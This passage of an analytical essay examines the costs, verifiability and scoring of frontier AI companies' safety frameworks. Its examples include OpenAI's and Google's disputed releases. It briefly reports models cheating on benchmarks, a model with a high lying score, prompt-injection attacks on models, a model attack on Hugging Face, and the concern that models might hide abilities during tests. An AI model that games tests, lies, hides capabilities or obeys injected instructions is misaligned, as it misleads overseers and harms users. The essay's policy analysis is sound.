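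The Future Society assumed this cost would not vary with the size of the model. The cost came to 0.59% of the investment in a model trained with 10^24 computing operations, and 0.02% for one trained with 10^26. Adding the extra internal and external evaluations raised the figures to 1.34% and 0.07%. These percentages depend on a generous measure of investment, which includes the full price of chips that a developer could reuse for its next model. Counting only the cost of renting chips for one training run would raise the percentages.

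American officials have tended to estimate the burden of documentation in hours. Will Rinehart reviewed two of their estimates in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025). Economists working for California expected a business to spend 120 hours in the first year on a risk assessment under the state's privacy rules, at a cost of $6,768. The US Commerce Department expected a proposed reporting rule for advanced AI models to take 5,000 hours a year across at most fifteen companies, or about 333 hours each if all fifteen had to report. Three industry groups objected that the federal figure was far too low.

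Rinehart also asked three chatbots to play the part of a compliance officer and estimate the hours. For the federal rule, ChatGPT's estimate for the first year was 280 hours, Grok's was 380 and Claude's was 1,140. These answers are better evidence of how uncertain the cost is than of Rinehart's inference that official estimates are too low, because one was below the official figure and the highest was four times the lowest.

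Government estimates of the time and money that paperwork takes have been unreliable. Rinehart cites a 2018 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the US Congress. The GAO examined 200 estimates and found one that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours.

*How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* reports a larger estimate from Germany's Federal Statistical Office, which in 2024 put the cost of bringing a high-risk system into compliance at about $600,000, plus $100,000 a year afterwards. The Act treats high-risk systems and general-purpose models as separate categories, so this is at best a rough comparison. All of these numbers are forecasts, and none measures what a developer has spent on a frontier safety framework.

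### The record of financial audits

Companies have much more experience with section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the US Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. In auditing, a control is a specific, testable procedure with an owner and a record, such as requiring a second employee to approve every payment above $10,000. Section 404(a) requires managers of public companies to assess their controls over financial reporting each year. Section 404(b) requires an outside auditor to attest to that assessment, though many smaller and newer companies are exempt.

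GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) tracked the audit fees of 98 companies from 2019 to 2023. Fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year a company lost its exemption, compared with $80,000 the year before and $47,000 the year after. The earlier increase may have occurred because some companies paid their auditors to test the controls early. GAO separately compared 96 companies and found that, after adjusting for revenue, costs were 19% higher for those subject to the outside audit.

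GAO warns that its sample does not represent all public companies. Auditors do not bill separately for section 404(b), so the analysts had to infer its cost from the total audit fee. That fee also excludes the time a company's staff spend finding documents and answering the auditor's questions.

GAO cites a survey of more than 500 people by the consulting firm Protiviti that gives some idea of these internal costs. Companies with revenue between $1 billion and $10 billion spent an average of $1 million to $1.3 million a year, and those with more than $10 billion spent about $1.8 million. Costs rose much more slowly than revenue, which suggests that a good part of them is fixed.

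Costs can also grow while the rules stay the same. A member of one company's audit committee told GAO that the hours auditors spent testing its controls had risen from 3,000 in 2012 to 8,000 in 2024, and the fees from about $900,000 to $3 million. The member blamed the demands of the board that oversees auditors. Board officials replied that its standard for these audits had not changed since 2007 and that it had applied the standard consistently. Even if both accounts are sincere, auditors who expect an inspection have a reason to test and record more than the standard requires.

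The benefits of this spending to companies and investors are less clear. One study that GAO reviewed looked at companies that later had to correct their accounts. Auditors had given an adverse opinion on the controls of 34% of them, either while the accounts were wrong or in the year before. The audits missed the other 66%, which had received a favourable opinion. Exempt companies also do not always do worse. From 2014 to 2016, an average of 2.5% of the smaller exempt companies made material corrections each year, compared with 2.7% of mid-sized companies that had the outside audit. The rate was 4% for a separate exempt group of mostly young companies, but their youth may explain that just as well as the lack of an audit.

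Documentation may also benefit people who don't pay for it. Lawrence Cunningham (2025), a corporate governance specialist, testified to a House committee that active investors often find the disclosures redundant, while passive investors rely on them as general protection. Each company pays for its own disclosures. AI is probably similar, since much of the benefit of a safety report goes to people who never buy the product.

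American policy has moved towards wider exemptions. The Securities and Exchange Commission has proposed a change that would exempt about 60% of the companies now subject to the outside audit, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *ICFR’s Role in the Public Company Accountability Framework*. The Center opposes exemptions on that scale, and it represents auditors, who would lose work.

### The same duty at two companies

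A fixed amount of documentation work takes a larger share of a smaller company's resources. Suppose two developers, one with 50 staff and one with 5,000, each release one model in a year and have the same duty to document it. Each employee works 1,800 hours a year. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Hours spent on | Developer with 50 staff | Developer with 5,000 staff |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 1,600 | 3,500 |
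| Internal review | 500 | 5,000 |
| Legal clearance | 900 | 3,000 |
| A second jurisdiction's version | 600 | 2,000 |
| Total | 3,600 | 13,500 |
| All staff time in the year | 90,000 | 9,000,000 |
| Share of staff time | 4% | 0.15% |

The large developer spends almost four times as many hours, because more teams have facts to contribute and more managers want to see the draft. But it has a hundred times the staff, so the share of staff time it spends on documentation is about 27 times smaller.

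Documentation could take more than 4% of safety specialists' time. If the small developer has four safety specialists and they do half of the documentation, they lose 1,800 of their 7,200 hours, or a quarter of their time. If the large one has 200 specialists who also do half, they lose less than 2% of their time.

This helps explain why small companies complain even though The Future Society's percentages are small. A developer with 50 staff may spend hundreds of millions of dollars on chips, so a few hundred thousand on documents looks trivial. But its specialists' time is much scarcer than its money, and it may be unable to hire more specialists quickly at any price.

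Legislators often respond by exempting small companies, as California does with its revenue threshold. Miles Brundage, in *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, sees a conflict between matching duties to risk and always sparing small businesses and open-source developers. He accepts that larger companies generally have riskier models, but calls the correlation loose and objects to writing it into law as a fixed rule. He thinks one strange result is that developers who openly release a model with systemic risk need not have any staff red-team it, while more is expected of those who offer the same model through an online interface, where they have more ways to prevent harm. It may be better to require small companies to run the same tests as large ones but let them write shorter reports.

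### Safety clutter

Construction and other hazardous industries have been accumulating safety paperwork for decades. In 2018, Drew Rae, David Provan and colleagues coined the term "safety clutter" for procedures, documents, roles and activities that people perform in the name of safety but that do not make operational work safer. A paper from RMIT, an Australian university, quotes their definition and cites safety researcher Sidney Dekker's argument that in many settings rules and procedures have multiplied without a matching improvement in safety.

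Rae's research combines ethnography (observing people in their workplaces), field experiments and theory-building, according to Slice's *How to reduce safety clutter*. A researcher quoted in myosh's *How organisations accumulate safety clutter and how to reduce it* said that none of the organisations studied demanded evidence before adding a safety activity, which made adding one easier than removing one. Such observation is good for showing how clutter builds up, but less good for showing how much there is or whether removing it would reduce accidents.

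The researchers' podcast, Safety of Work's *What is safety clutter?*, covers several ways in which clutter arises. Three of them have obvious counterparts in AI development:

- Duplication: a company describes the same biological threat separately in its framework, its system card and a report to a regulator.
- Generalisation: every model goes through a long review for weapons risk, including a small one that only transcribes speech.
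- Overspecification: a policy fixes the exact questions for a test, and staff keep asking them after every new model answers them all.

A second team that independently repeats a safety test may catch the first team's mistake, but copying the first team's result into another document adds no such protection. Rae says in the podcast that if two activities perform the same function, at least one of them is unnecessary, which does not hold for some safety work.

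Clutter is also hard to remove. Helen Lingard reports in *What is safety clutter, really?* that construction companies are reluctant to remove it despite concerns about bloated systems. One likely reason is that a manager may be blamed for an accident after dropping a check, but not for keeping a useless form. According to the myosh article, simplification can even make the problem worse, because a company may replace several specific procedures with a general one that applies to people who never needed it.

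AI developers will probably find clutter harder to identify than construction companies do, because a developer can't count the catastrophes its paperwork prevented. A construction company can at least count injuries before and after it drops a form. A developer can still ask who uses each document and what that person would do differently without it. It can also give each requirement an expiry date, so that somebody has to argue for keeping it.

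### Early, rough commitments

To limit the burden of documentation, Karnofsky instead proposes publishing rough safety commitments early and revising them often. He helped METR develop the idea behind frontier safety frameworks and later led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy. He is married to Anthropic's president and has disclosed a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

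In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, written while he was at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Karnofsky (2024) starts from the observation that mature risk management depends on experience. Nuclear regulators can quantify a limited set of accidents that would damage a reactor core, and drug regulators can measure a medicine's effects on health in trials. AI has a much wider range of possible harms, and the most serious ones involve models that do not exist yet. Getting solid answers could take decades.

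Waiting for those answers would mean either stopping AI development for a long time or letting it continue without safeguards, and he finds neither option attractive or realistic. He thinks companies should instead treat a safety framework like the first version of a software product, which they publish, try to follow, and correct when something goes wrong. In his view, doing this produces the evidence needed to write better rules.

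Critics complained that the early frameworks were vague. Karnofsky replies that the realistic alternative was usually no commitment. He would rather judge companies on how often they revise their frameworks and whether they resolve the questions they left open. Laws are harder to revise, since each change means another political fight. He therefore suggests that legislators might require something general, such as an outside audit, and leave the details to companies.

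Experience at Anthropic supports part of this. In his 2026 post, Karnofsky credits the old policy with pushing the company to make its models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. But the policy's fixed commitment to pause if models reached the higher thresholds had also started to distort the assessment of whether they had. Karnofsky describes enormous pressure to conclude that they had not.

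Even a voluntary document can be slow to change. Karnofsky began pushing for the new version of Anthropic's policy in February 2025, and the company published it a year later. He says the time and effort this took show that the company could not simply revise its policy whenever it liked.

Some readers who commented on Karnofsky's post on the forum LessWrong drew a different conclusion. One wrote that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time, and that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company. Another said that people had chosen careers partly because of the promise to pause. Karnofsky answered that anyone should expect a completely new kind of framework to change dramatically, and that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom.

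Both sides have a point because a safety framework is a plan and also a promise. A team that discovers its test no longer works should change the plan at once, but people who rely on the promise need to know that the company will keep it even when that becomes expensive. Karnofsky's approach works much better for the plan than for the promise.

An unfinished framework can still contain a few commitments that outsiders can hold a company to. Google DeepMind called its first framework exploratory but said it aimed to implement it fully by early 2025, so anyone could ask then whether it had. A company could leave its tests open to revision while fixing the date of the next version and keeping every old version public. It could also promise to judge each release by the text in force when testing began. The company could still weaken its framework, but applying the weaker version to a release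 already being tested would break that promise.

### Drafting with AI

AI models can now produce a competent first draft of a long report in minutes, but no published study appears to have measured whether AI drafting reduces the total work that AI safety documents require, including the time people spend reviewing and reading them.

The nearest evidence comes from financial audits. GAO reports that companies have invested heavily in AI and other technology for their section 404 work. Representatives of financial executives told GAO that auditors must test these systems in the first year, which makes the audit more complex and expensive. Protiviti expects costs to fall as the systems mature. The software runs and checks controls as well as documenting them, and GAO gives no separate figure for AI.

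In the invented example above, writing accounts for 3,500 of the large developer's 13,500 hours. If AI halved that, the company would save 1,750 hours. But AI also makes it easy to write a longer report. If the report grew by 100 pages and each page took three minutes to read, each reader would spend five more hours on it, and 350 readers would together spend the 1,750 hours saved. Many of them would work for regulators, universities or newspapers, so the company would still save time even though the total hours stayed the same. Lawyers would also have more text to clear, and engineers would have to check claims that none of them had written.

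AI drafting could also remove the most useful part of the work. Karnofsky valued the ASL-3 report because the people writing it had to find out how the safeguards worked and where they were weak. A team that receives a finished draft may correct its errors without investigating the safeguards.

Using AI to read records may be more promising than using it to write them. Anthropic plans to keep central records of all its critical AI development work and have AI search them for security threats and for worrying behaviour by employees or models. Detailed logs could then take less staff time, because people would need to read only the entries the AI flagged. Somebody would still have to check a sample of the rest, since the AI could miss problems.

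## What outsiders can verify

Outsiders can examine a company's framework, its system cards, whatever else it chooses to publish, and its models once they go on sale. How much they can verify from these depends on which promise they are checking.

A commitment is verifiable to a given checker if the evidence available to that checker would look different had the company broken it. For example, Anthropic has promised to show each unredacted Risk Report to at least 200 employees. A member of the public cannot tell whether the company keeps this promise. An employee who received a report knows at least that she got a copy, and an auditor with the distribution list could probably check the number of recipients in minutes.

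*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) divides the information a checker might use into four kinds: structural, procedural, operational and technical. Suppose a company has promised to test whether its model could help someone make biological weapons. An organisation chart (structural) shows that a team exists to do the testing. An internal report (procedural) shows that the team wrote up a test and gives a date. Interviews with the testers (operational) may reveal that they had two days and gave up early. Computer logs (technical) show when the test ran and on which version of the model. The public usually sees, at most, the organisation chart and selected parts of the report.

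Much of what companies publish also counts for little under this definition. A statement in a system card that a model was tested extensively is weak evidence of care, because it would probably appear whether the testing was careful or rushed. A table that gives the number of attempts, the tools the testers used and the tasks the model failed is stronger evidence. A company that had skipped the test would have to invent those details, and its own staff could expose the lie.

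### How much a pass is worth

Outsiders who cannot check a company themselves may hear that it passed a reviewer's check. How much this should raise their confidence that the company keeps its promises depends mainly on how often companies that break their promises also pass.

Let *p* be the chance an outsider gave the company of complying before the review. Let *a* be the share of compliant companies that pass, and *b* the share of non-compliant companies that pass. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that a company complies, given that it passed, is

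*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

In an example with invented numbers, 700 of 1,000 companies comply, so *p* is 70%. An easy review passes 95% of the compliant companies (665) and 80% of the other 300 (240). Of the 905 companies that pass, about 73% comply, so outsiders have learned almost nothing. A hard review passes the same 665 compliant companies but only 20% of the others (60). Of the 725 that pass, about 92% comply.

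| Invented example | Easy review | Hard review |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant companies that pass | 95% | 95% |
| Non-compliant companies that pass | 80% | 20% |
| Confidence after a pass, starting from 70% | 73% | 92% |
| Confidence after a fail, starting from 70% | 37% | 13% |
| Confidence after a pass, starting from 30% | 34% | 67% |

The easy review is much more informative when a company fails it than when it passes. Few companies fail, and most of those have broken their promises, so after a fail, confidence that the company kept its promises drops from 70% to 37%.

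The bottom row of the table covers people who distrust the company, whom a review most needs to persuade. A sceptic who initially sees a 30% chance that the company complies and a supporter who sees a 70% chance are still about 40 points apart after the company passes the easy review. After it passes the hard one, they are 25 points apart, and even the sceptic thinks the company probably complies.

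Repeating an easy review is a poor substitute for a hard one. With these numbers, a company would need about nine easy passes to earn as much confidence as one hard pass. That assumes each review has an independent chance of catching the fault, which isn't true if the reviewer never asks for the logs and so misses the same problem every time.

Nobody knows *b* for reviews of AI safety frameworks, because there is no list of companies known to have broken their frameworks to check the verdicts against. For financial audits, the study of corrected accounts that GAO reviewed suggests a *b* of 66%. If *b* were the same for framework reviews and the other numbers were unchanged, a pass would raise confidence from 70% to 77%. This is a very rough comparison, because a company with sound controls can still make a mistake in its accounts.

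The same formula applies when no one has reported a breach. If a company had missed a publication date, journalists and rivals would have noticed, so the lack of reports is strong evidence that it met the date. The lack of reports is very weak evidence that a company ran an internal test, because the public would hear of a skipped test only if an employee spoke up or something went wrong.

### Six promises, graded

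The table below grades six promises by whether someone with only public documents could show that the company had broken them. "Yes" means they could, and "in part" means they could catch only some breaches. "No" means the company could break the promise without changing the public record. "Nothing to break" means no conduct would count as a breach.

Anthropic's two promises come from its current policy, and OpenAI's come from the 2025 text that it is now rewriting. The Amazon and xAI wording comes from the versions examined in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), and either company may have changed it since.

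| Subject | Promise | What a public reader could establish | Verifiable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Anthropic will publish a Risk Report every three to six months | Whether a report appeared, and when | Yes |
| Test results | For major deployments, OpenAI will release the scope of its testing, its results for each tracked risk and its reasons for deploying | Whether a statement on these subjects appeared, but not whether it is accurate or complete | In part |
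| Security | Amazon uses named encryption standards | Nothing, unless a theft or leak brings the facts out | No |
| Internal use | OpenAI will have safeguards during development for any model that reaches Critical, even one it does not plan to release | Nothing about a model OpenAI has not disclosed | No |
| Halting | Anthropic "would strongly consider" a pause where its firmer commitments do not apply | Whether it announced a pause, but not whether it considered one | No |
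| Outside input | xAI "may" give vetted outside testers unredacted versions of its publications | Whether xAI mentions having done so | Nothing to break |

Amazon's framework shows that a precise commitment can be impossible for the public to check. It devotes nearly three pages to security and names the encryption standard and key management service the company uses. Stelling's team gave Amazon 74% for measures against theft, the highest mark of the twelve companies. The security details would be very useful to an auditor with access to Amazon's systems, but members of the public have to take Amazon's word for them.

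Internal use is hard for outsiders to observe even when a company is fairly open about it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard by a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, found that only OpenAI had explained how its external testing relates to its use of models inside the company. OpenAI said external testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. The public learned of this gap because OpenAI answered a survey question, and nothing it promised in its framework would have revealed it.

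Some promises about test results are easier to check than OpenAI's. In August 2025, xAI set a limit based on MASK, a test of how often a model lies. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, xAI could not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time. One week later, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher thinks the danger of losing control is, if anything, greater for models that act on their own, as coding models often do. But nobody disputed the score, which anyone could compare with the limit, so xAI had to defend itself on the scope of the rule.

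The grades do not measure how much a promise matters. Anthropic could publish every Risk Report on time and fill it with poor reasoning. The promises on security, internal use and halting would do the most of any in the table to contain a dangerous model, but the public cannot verify any of them.

### Will, may and if

Small changes of wording can move a promise from one grade to another. Consider four versions of an invented commitment to outside testing:

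1. Outside testers will examine every new model before release, and the system card will name them.
2. Outside testers will examine every new model that scores above 60% on a named public test.
3. Outside testers will examine every new model that we judge to pose significant new risks.
4. We may invite outside testers to examine new models where appropriate.

Anyone can check the first version by reading the system card and asking the testers. The second is conditional but still fairly easy to check, because outsiders can run the public test to see whether the condition holds. The third depends on a judgement made inside the company. If no testing takes place, the public cannot tell whether the company broke its promise or decided that the model posed no new risk, though an auditor who could read the record of that decision might be able to. Even an auditor could not check the fourth version,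 because a company that never invites anyone has still done what it said.

Outsiders can more easily verify a conditional commitment when the condition depends on public information. Meta's framework requires a halt only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. To check that, an outsider would have to know what Meta's model and every rival model can do. Anthropic's conditional commitment to hold back a model is similarly hard to check because it depends on Anthropic's own evidence about its rivals.

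Real frameworks have moved down this scale. Stelling and colleagues compared xAI's February 2025 draft with its published August version. In the draft, xAI promised to notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases, but in August it wrote "we may notify". It also dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. In version 2.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind wrote that its safety cases (structured arguments that a model is safe enough) "will be updated" through testing and new threat models. In version 3.0, it wrote that they "may be updated if deemed necessary".

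A company may have good reasons for such changes. It may have found that a fixed duty made no sense in half the cases it covered, and its staff may work exactly as before. Stelling's team accepts this, but points out that outsiders can't distinguish a sensible correction from a retreat when the company gives no reasons. The team contrasts these revisions with Anthropic's removal of its pause pledge in 2026, which the company explained publicly at length. Critics could respond to the stated reasons, although the explanation made the new wording no easier to verify.

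Discretion is also less of a problem if someone with inside access can report how the company uses it. An auditor could not find xAI in breach of a sentence that uses "may", but could tell the public if xAI had gone two years without showing anyone the unredacted text.

### What the scorecards measure

Several groups now publish scores for AI companies' safety efforts. These groups may be scoring a company's text (what it promised), its disclosures (what it says it did) or its conduct (what it or its models actually did), and a company with terrible conduct can still score well on its text.

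Stelling's team scored the text of twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most of the team's members work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. A company could score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion.

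Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The benchmark is deliberately ambitious, so a low score partly reflects how young the field is. But the team also calculated that a company would score 54% if it copied the best existing answer to each criterion, so most companies could improve a great deal by adopting what their rivals already do.

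Seven of the twelve companies got zero for internal audit, and the best, Microsoft, got 50%. For external audit, G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, scored 90% because it had promised annual outside audits of its compliance. SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, as the team discloses. Anthropic scored 75% for external audit and OpenAI 50%, while Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI each got 10%. All twelve companies got zero on whether they promise to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression.

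The assessment acknowledges two important limits. It scored whether a promise was present, not whether it was any good, so a company could score well by setting precise thresholds far too high. It also took the frameworks at face value. As an example of what this can miss, it notes that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework committed the company to sharing evaluation results. Some scores are also out of date. Anthropic's 34%, for example, is for the policy it replaced in February 2026.

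Outsiders need evidence beyond the text of a commitment to tell whether a company kept it. In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues used public disclosures to score AI companies on the voluntary commitments they had made to the White House in 2023, such as testing models before release and protecting model weights. Disclosures are better evidence of conduct than the promises themselves, but a company that did the work without disclosing it would still score badly, and one that described its work well might score better than it deserved.

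The Future of Life Institute mixes all three. Its latest index, from July 2026, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. Staff collected public documents, news reports, test results and answers to a survey, which five of the companies returned. Seven outside experts then gave grades on the American scale, from A (4.0) to F (0). Each expert graded only some of the areas and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades.

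The highest overall grade was a C+. Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 and Meta 1.32. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud scored just under 0.9, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The institute used SaferAI's list of indicators to grade safety frameworks, so those grades mostly cover the text of the frameworks. The risk assessment grades cover tests that companies have run and disclosed. The institute found that no company had run a human uplift trial (such as the biological weapons trial with untrained participants) on the flagship models in the index. The grades for current harms come closest to measuring conduct, because they include models' safety test results, lawsuits over deaths and other incidents.

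The institute's reviewers thought the quality of Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable, but they marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and for other cases of suppressing dissent. Someone who scored only the policy would have missed this. The choice of what to score also affects the rankings. Meta finished one point above Google DeepMind in SaferAI's assessment of text and well below it in the institute's broader index.

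The institute acknowledges that it cannot check individual company claims, so it assumes that official reports are truthful. It also says it often can't tell whether a company has poor safety practices or merely poor transparency. It stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, so OpenAI's grade does not reflect its models' attack on Hugging Face the following month.

Outsiders can directly test how released models behave. In December 2026 the startup Gray Swan launched a tracker with 17 benchmarks, described in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated to get a better score in 0.8% of cases, while Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 62.8%. Attackers who hid malicious instructions in material that a model was processing compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time, compared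 with 94.3% for an open model from Nvidia.

Gray Swan says it pays for these public evaluations itself and controls the findings, though it has also developed new benchmarks with Nvidia. Outsiders can use the results without trusting a developer's account of its own testing. But the results show how a model behaves, not whether its developer followed its safety framework. A model could behave well even if its developer skipped every review it had promised, or badly even if the developer followed its framework fully. The results can prove a breach only if the company has promised a particular score, as xAI did with MASK.

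### Two disputes over an alleged breach

The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with GPT-5.3-Codex. It says OpenAI violated its own Preparedness Framework by releasing the model in February 2026. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI had classified as High in cybersecurity. Gallagher, who sets out the group's case, argues that under the framework this classification should also have triggered safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

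The main evidence came from OpenAI's safety report. In the introduction, the company wrote that it was activating the safeguards associated with the High classification. On page 29, it acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

In its defence, OpenAI said the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant the misalignment safeguards to apply only if a model was also capable of long-range autonomy, roughly the ability to work alone on long tasks. Outside commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler examined the wording and concluded that it was not ambiguous.

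The disagreement was over what a sentence in the framework meant, and few of the facts were in dispute. Everyone agreed on how OpenAI had classified the model and that it had released it, and OpenAI itself had raised the doubt about its safeguards. More evidence about the model would not have resolved the disagreement. Somebody would have had to rule on what the sentence meant, and Gallagher points out that no independent body exists to do so before a model is released. A court could rule afterwards if California's attorney general brought a case under SB 53, but his suit over the Hugging Face attack was not brought under that law.

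OpenAI's reading would also make the promise much harder to verify. According to Gallagher, the company says it has no robust way to evaluate long-range autonomy. If the safeguards depend on an ability that OpenAI cannot reliably measure, even an auditor with full access may be unable to tell whether they are required. A cautious company could apply the safeguards until it had a good test, but OpenAI's reading doesn't seem to require that.

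This dispute became public only because OpenAI published an awkward paragraph, without which The Midas Project would have had much less evidence. Company lawyers may well conclude that such paragraphs should be left out, so watchdogs who want candour have some reason to treat a disclosed problem more gently than a concealed one.

A dispute with Google the same month depended on facts that outsiders could not see. On February 12, 2026, Google released an updated "Deep Think" mode for its Gemini 3 model. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google commits in its framework to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The Midas Project asked whether Google had published any such evaluations.

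A spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations covered it. When the group followed up, Google added that it had run additional safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher took this as a sign that Deep Think had been running on a new model, and that people had been using it for seven days while Google pointed to tests of its predecessor.

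The public evidence gives some reason to suspect a breach but does not establish one. A jump from 31.1% to 84.6% looks like a material increase in the ordinary sense. But a company can also raise scores by letting the same model spend longer on each problem, so the jump does not prove that Google had switched models. In the clause that Gallagher cites, Google promises to evaluate but not to publish the results. Whether it kept that promise probably depends on whether it ran additional tests before launch. Until Google replied, the public record would have looked the same either way, and nobody outside the company has checked what it said in its reply.

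Someone with access to Google's records could have settled this quickly by looking up which model was running and when each test was run. Anyone could have checked the promise if Google had also committed to publishing a dated summary of the evaluation with every update.

Both accounts come from the accuser, who only summarizes the companies' replies. Gallagher concludes that companies tend not to keep commitments that conflict with releasing a model. Her examples are consistent with that, but a watchdog looks for failures, and nobody has counted how often companies have delayed or changed a model to comply.

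### When a company keeps every promise

Gallagher also doubts that better checking would be enough. She describes the separate framework that Anthropic wrote to satisfy California's law as thin, with risk levels but no binding safeguards attached to them. She argues that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed it, because it was easy to comply with.

A more basic objection applies even to demanding frameworks. Joe Collman, Joe Rogero and William Brewer made it in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for warning that superintelligent AI could kill everyone, though they wrote in their own names. In Collman, Rogero and Brewer's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, they reviewed five frameworks dating from December 2023 to March 2025. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

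1. Developers build their frameworks around a list of dangers they can foresee, with a test and a safeguard for each.
2. The list is incomplete, because a more capable model may cause harm in ways nobody predicted.
3. The tests are imperfect too. They show the least that a model can do, and a sufficiently capable model might hide its abilities.
4. A company that follows its framework perfectly has therefore dealt with the dangers that it listed and detected, and the remaining risk could still be unacceptable.
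5. By presenting such a framework as a way of managing catastrophic risk, without estimating what remains, the company implies more confidence than it has grounds for.

They compare the situation to crossing a minefield. It is sensible to avoid the mines you can detect and to get better at detecting them, but you also need a plan for the ones you can't. They found that companies made some attempt to avoid the detectable mines and almost none to plan for the others.

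One of their examples is persuasion. In the policy they reviewed, Anthropic acknowledged that highly persuasive models might be dangerous but left them out of its commitments because it did not yet understand the risk well enough. Elsewhere in the policy, it promised to make a compelling case that it was not overlooking any threat that posed a substantial risk. They argue that failing to understand a danger well is not evidence that it is small.

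Suppose that, without safeguards, the dangers listed in a company's framework carry a 2% chance of catastrophe and unlisted dangers carry another 1%, for a total of about 3%. If the company follows its framework perfectly and removes nine-tenths of the listed risk, the total falls to about 1.2%, five-sixths of which comes from unlisted dangers. Compliance is worthwhile because it cuts the total by more than half. But the public could learn nothing from a flawless compliance review about the unlisted 1%, or about whether a private company should be allowed to take a 1.2% risk of catastrophe.

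Companies have since rewritten all five frameworks that Collman and his co-authors read, so some of the criticisms of particular sentences no longer apply. The general complaint is better supported by Stelling's team's assessment of twelve frameworks. Nine companies scored zero on whether they had a process to find previously unknown kinds of risk, and the other three scored no more than 10%. No company stated how likely a severe harm would have to be before it became unacceptable. OpenAI's 2023 framework included a dedicated effort to look for new categories of danger, but Stelling's team found no equivalent in the later one.

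Collman and colleagues want each company to publish its estimate of the total risk, including risk from dangers nobody has identified. They also want it to publish how reliable it thinks its safeguards are and how much remaining risk it would accept. They point out that NASA often publishes its estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure and the level of risk at which it would stop. They accept that an AI company's figure may be a guess, but think a public guess is better than an assumption nobody can examine.

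This is the weakest part of their case, because a number can create unwarranted confidence as easily as a list can. NASA can test components and count past failures, while an AI company has little comparable data on catastrophes that have never happened. If a company put its total risk at 0.1% and the truth were 1%, outsiders, and probably the company's own staff, would see the same evidence for years. A checker therefore could not verify the estimate, even with full access.

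Publishing the number could still help if the company also had to publish its reasons. Critics could then challenge a specific step, such as an assumption that testers would notice a model hiding its abilities. Outsiders would also see if the company raised its accepted risk from 0.1% to 1%, whereas a company that promises only to keep risk "acceptable" can accept more risk without changing its published wording.

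## Box-ticking

Box-ticking means meeting the form of a requirement without achieving its intended result. A company can do this even if it keeps every promise in its framework.

In a company's files, box-ticking can look the same as several other kinds of conduct. Suppose that four companies have all promised the biological weapons trial with untrained participants, and that each files a report on the trial:

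- Company A never ran it. The report is false, so this is fraud.
- Company B gave six volunteers one afternoon, because that was the cheapest trial that fitted the wording. Nobody asked whether it could have revealed a danger. This is box-ticking.
- Company C ran exactly the trial that the framework's authors had in mind, with no extra participants or hours. It did the minimum honestly, and the minimum was enough.
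- Company D spent months on a demanding trial of written planning. But its model was most dangerous at helping novices work out why an experiment had failed, which the trial did not cover. Its staff worked sincerely on the wrong measure.

Companies B and D both missed the danger. If they found out, Company D would replace the trial, while Company B would answer that the framework requires a trial and that it held one. An auditor can't observe this attitude directly, but can ask whether the company has ever changed a test after learning that the test missed something.

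Whether box-ticking is fraud depends on what the company says about its work. Company B deceives nobody if it accurately reports that its trial used six volunteers and lasted one afternoon, but calling the trial rigorous may be the kind of misleading statement that California's SB 53 prohibits.

### How box-ticking arises

A measure can gradually replace the goal it was chosen to track. Testers who spend longer on a model tend to find more, so hours of testing are a reasonable sign of thoroughness. But if a company starts to judge its teams by hours, a team can leave an automated test running overnight, and the hours no longer indicate much about thoroughness. This is often called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, and it can happen without anyone being cynical. Anthropic's old three-month testing interval, which led teams to test frequently rather than thoroughly,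 is a mild example.

Measuring some work can also draw effort away from work that nobody measures. Suppose a team has 100 hours to examine a model and divides them equally between a fixed list of tests and an open-ended search for new dangers. A reviewer who sees only the list asks for ten more tests, which take two hours each. The search shrinks from 50 hours to 30, while the company's record looks better.

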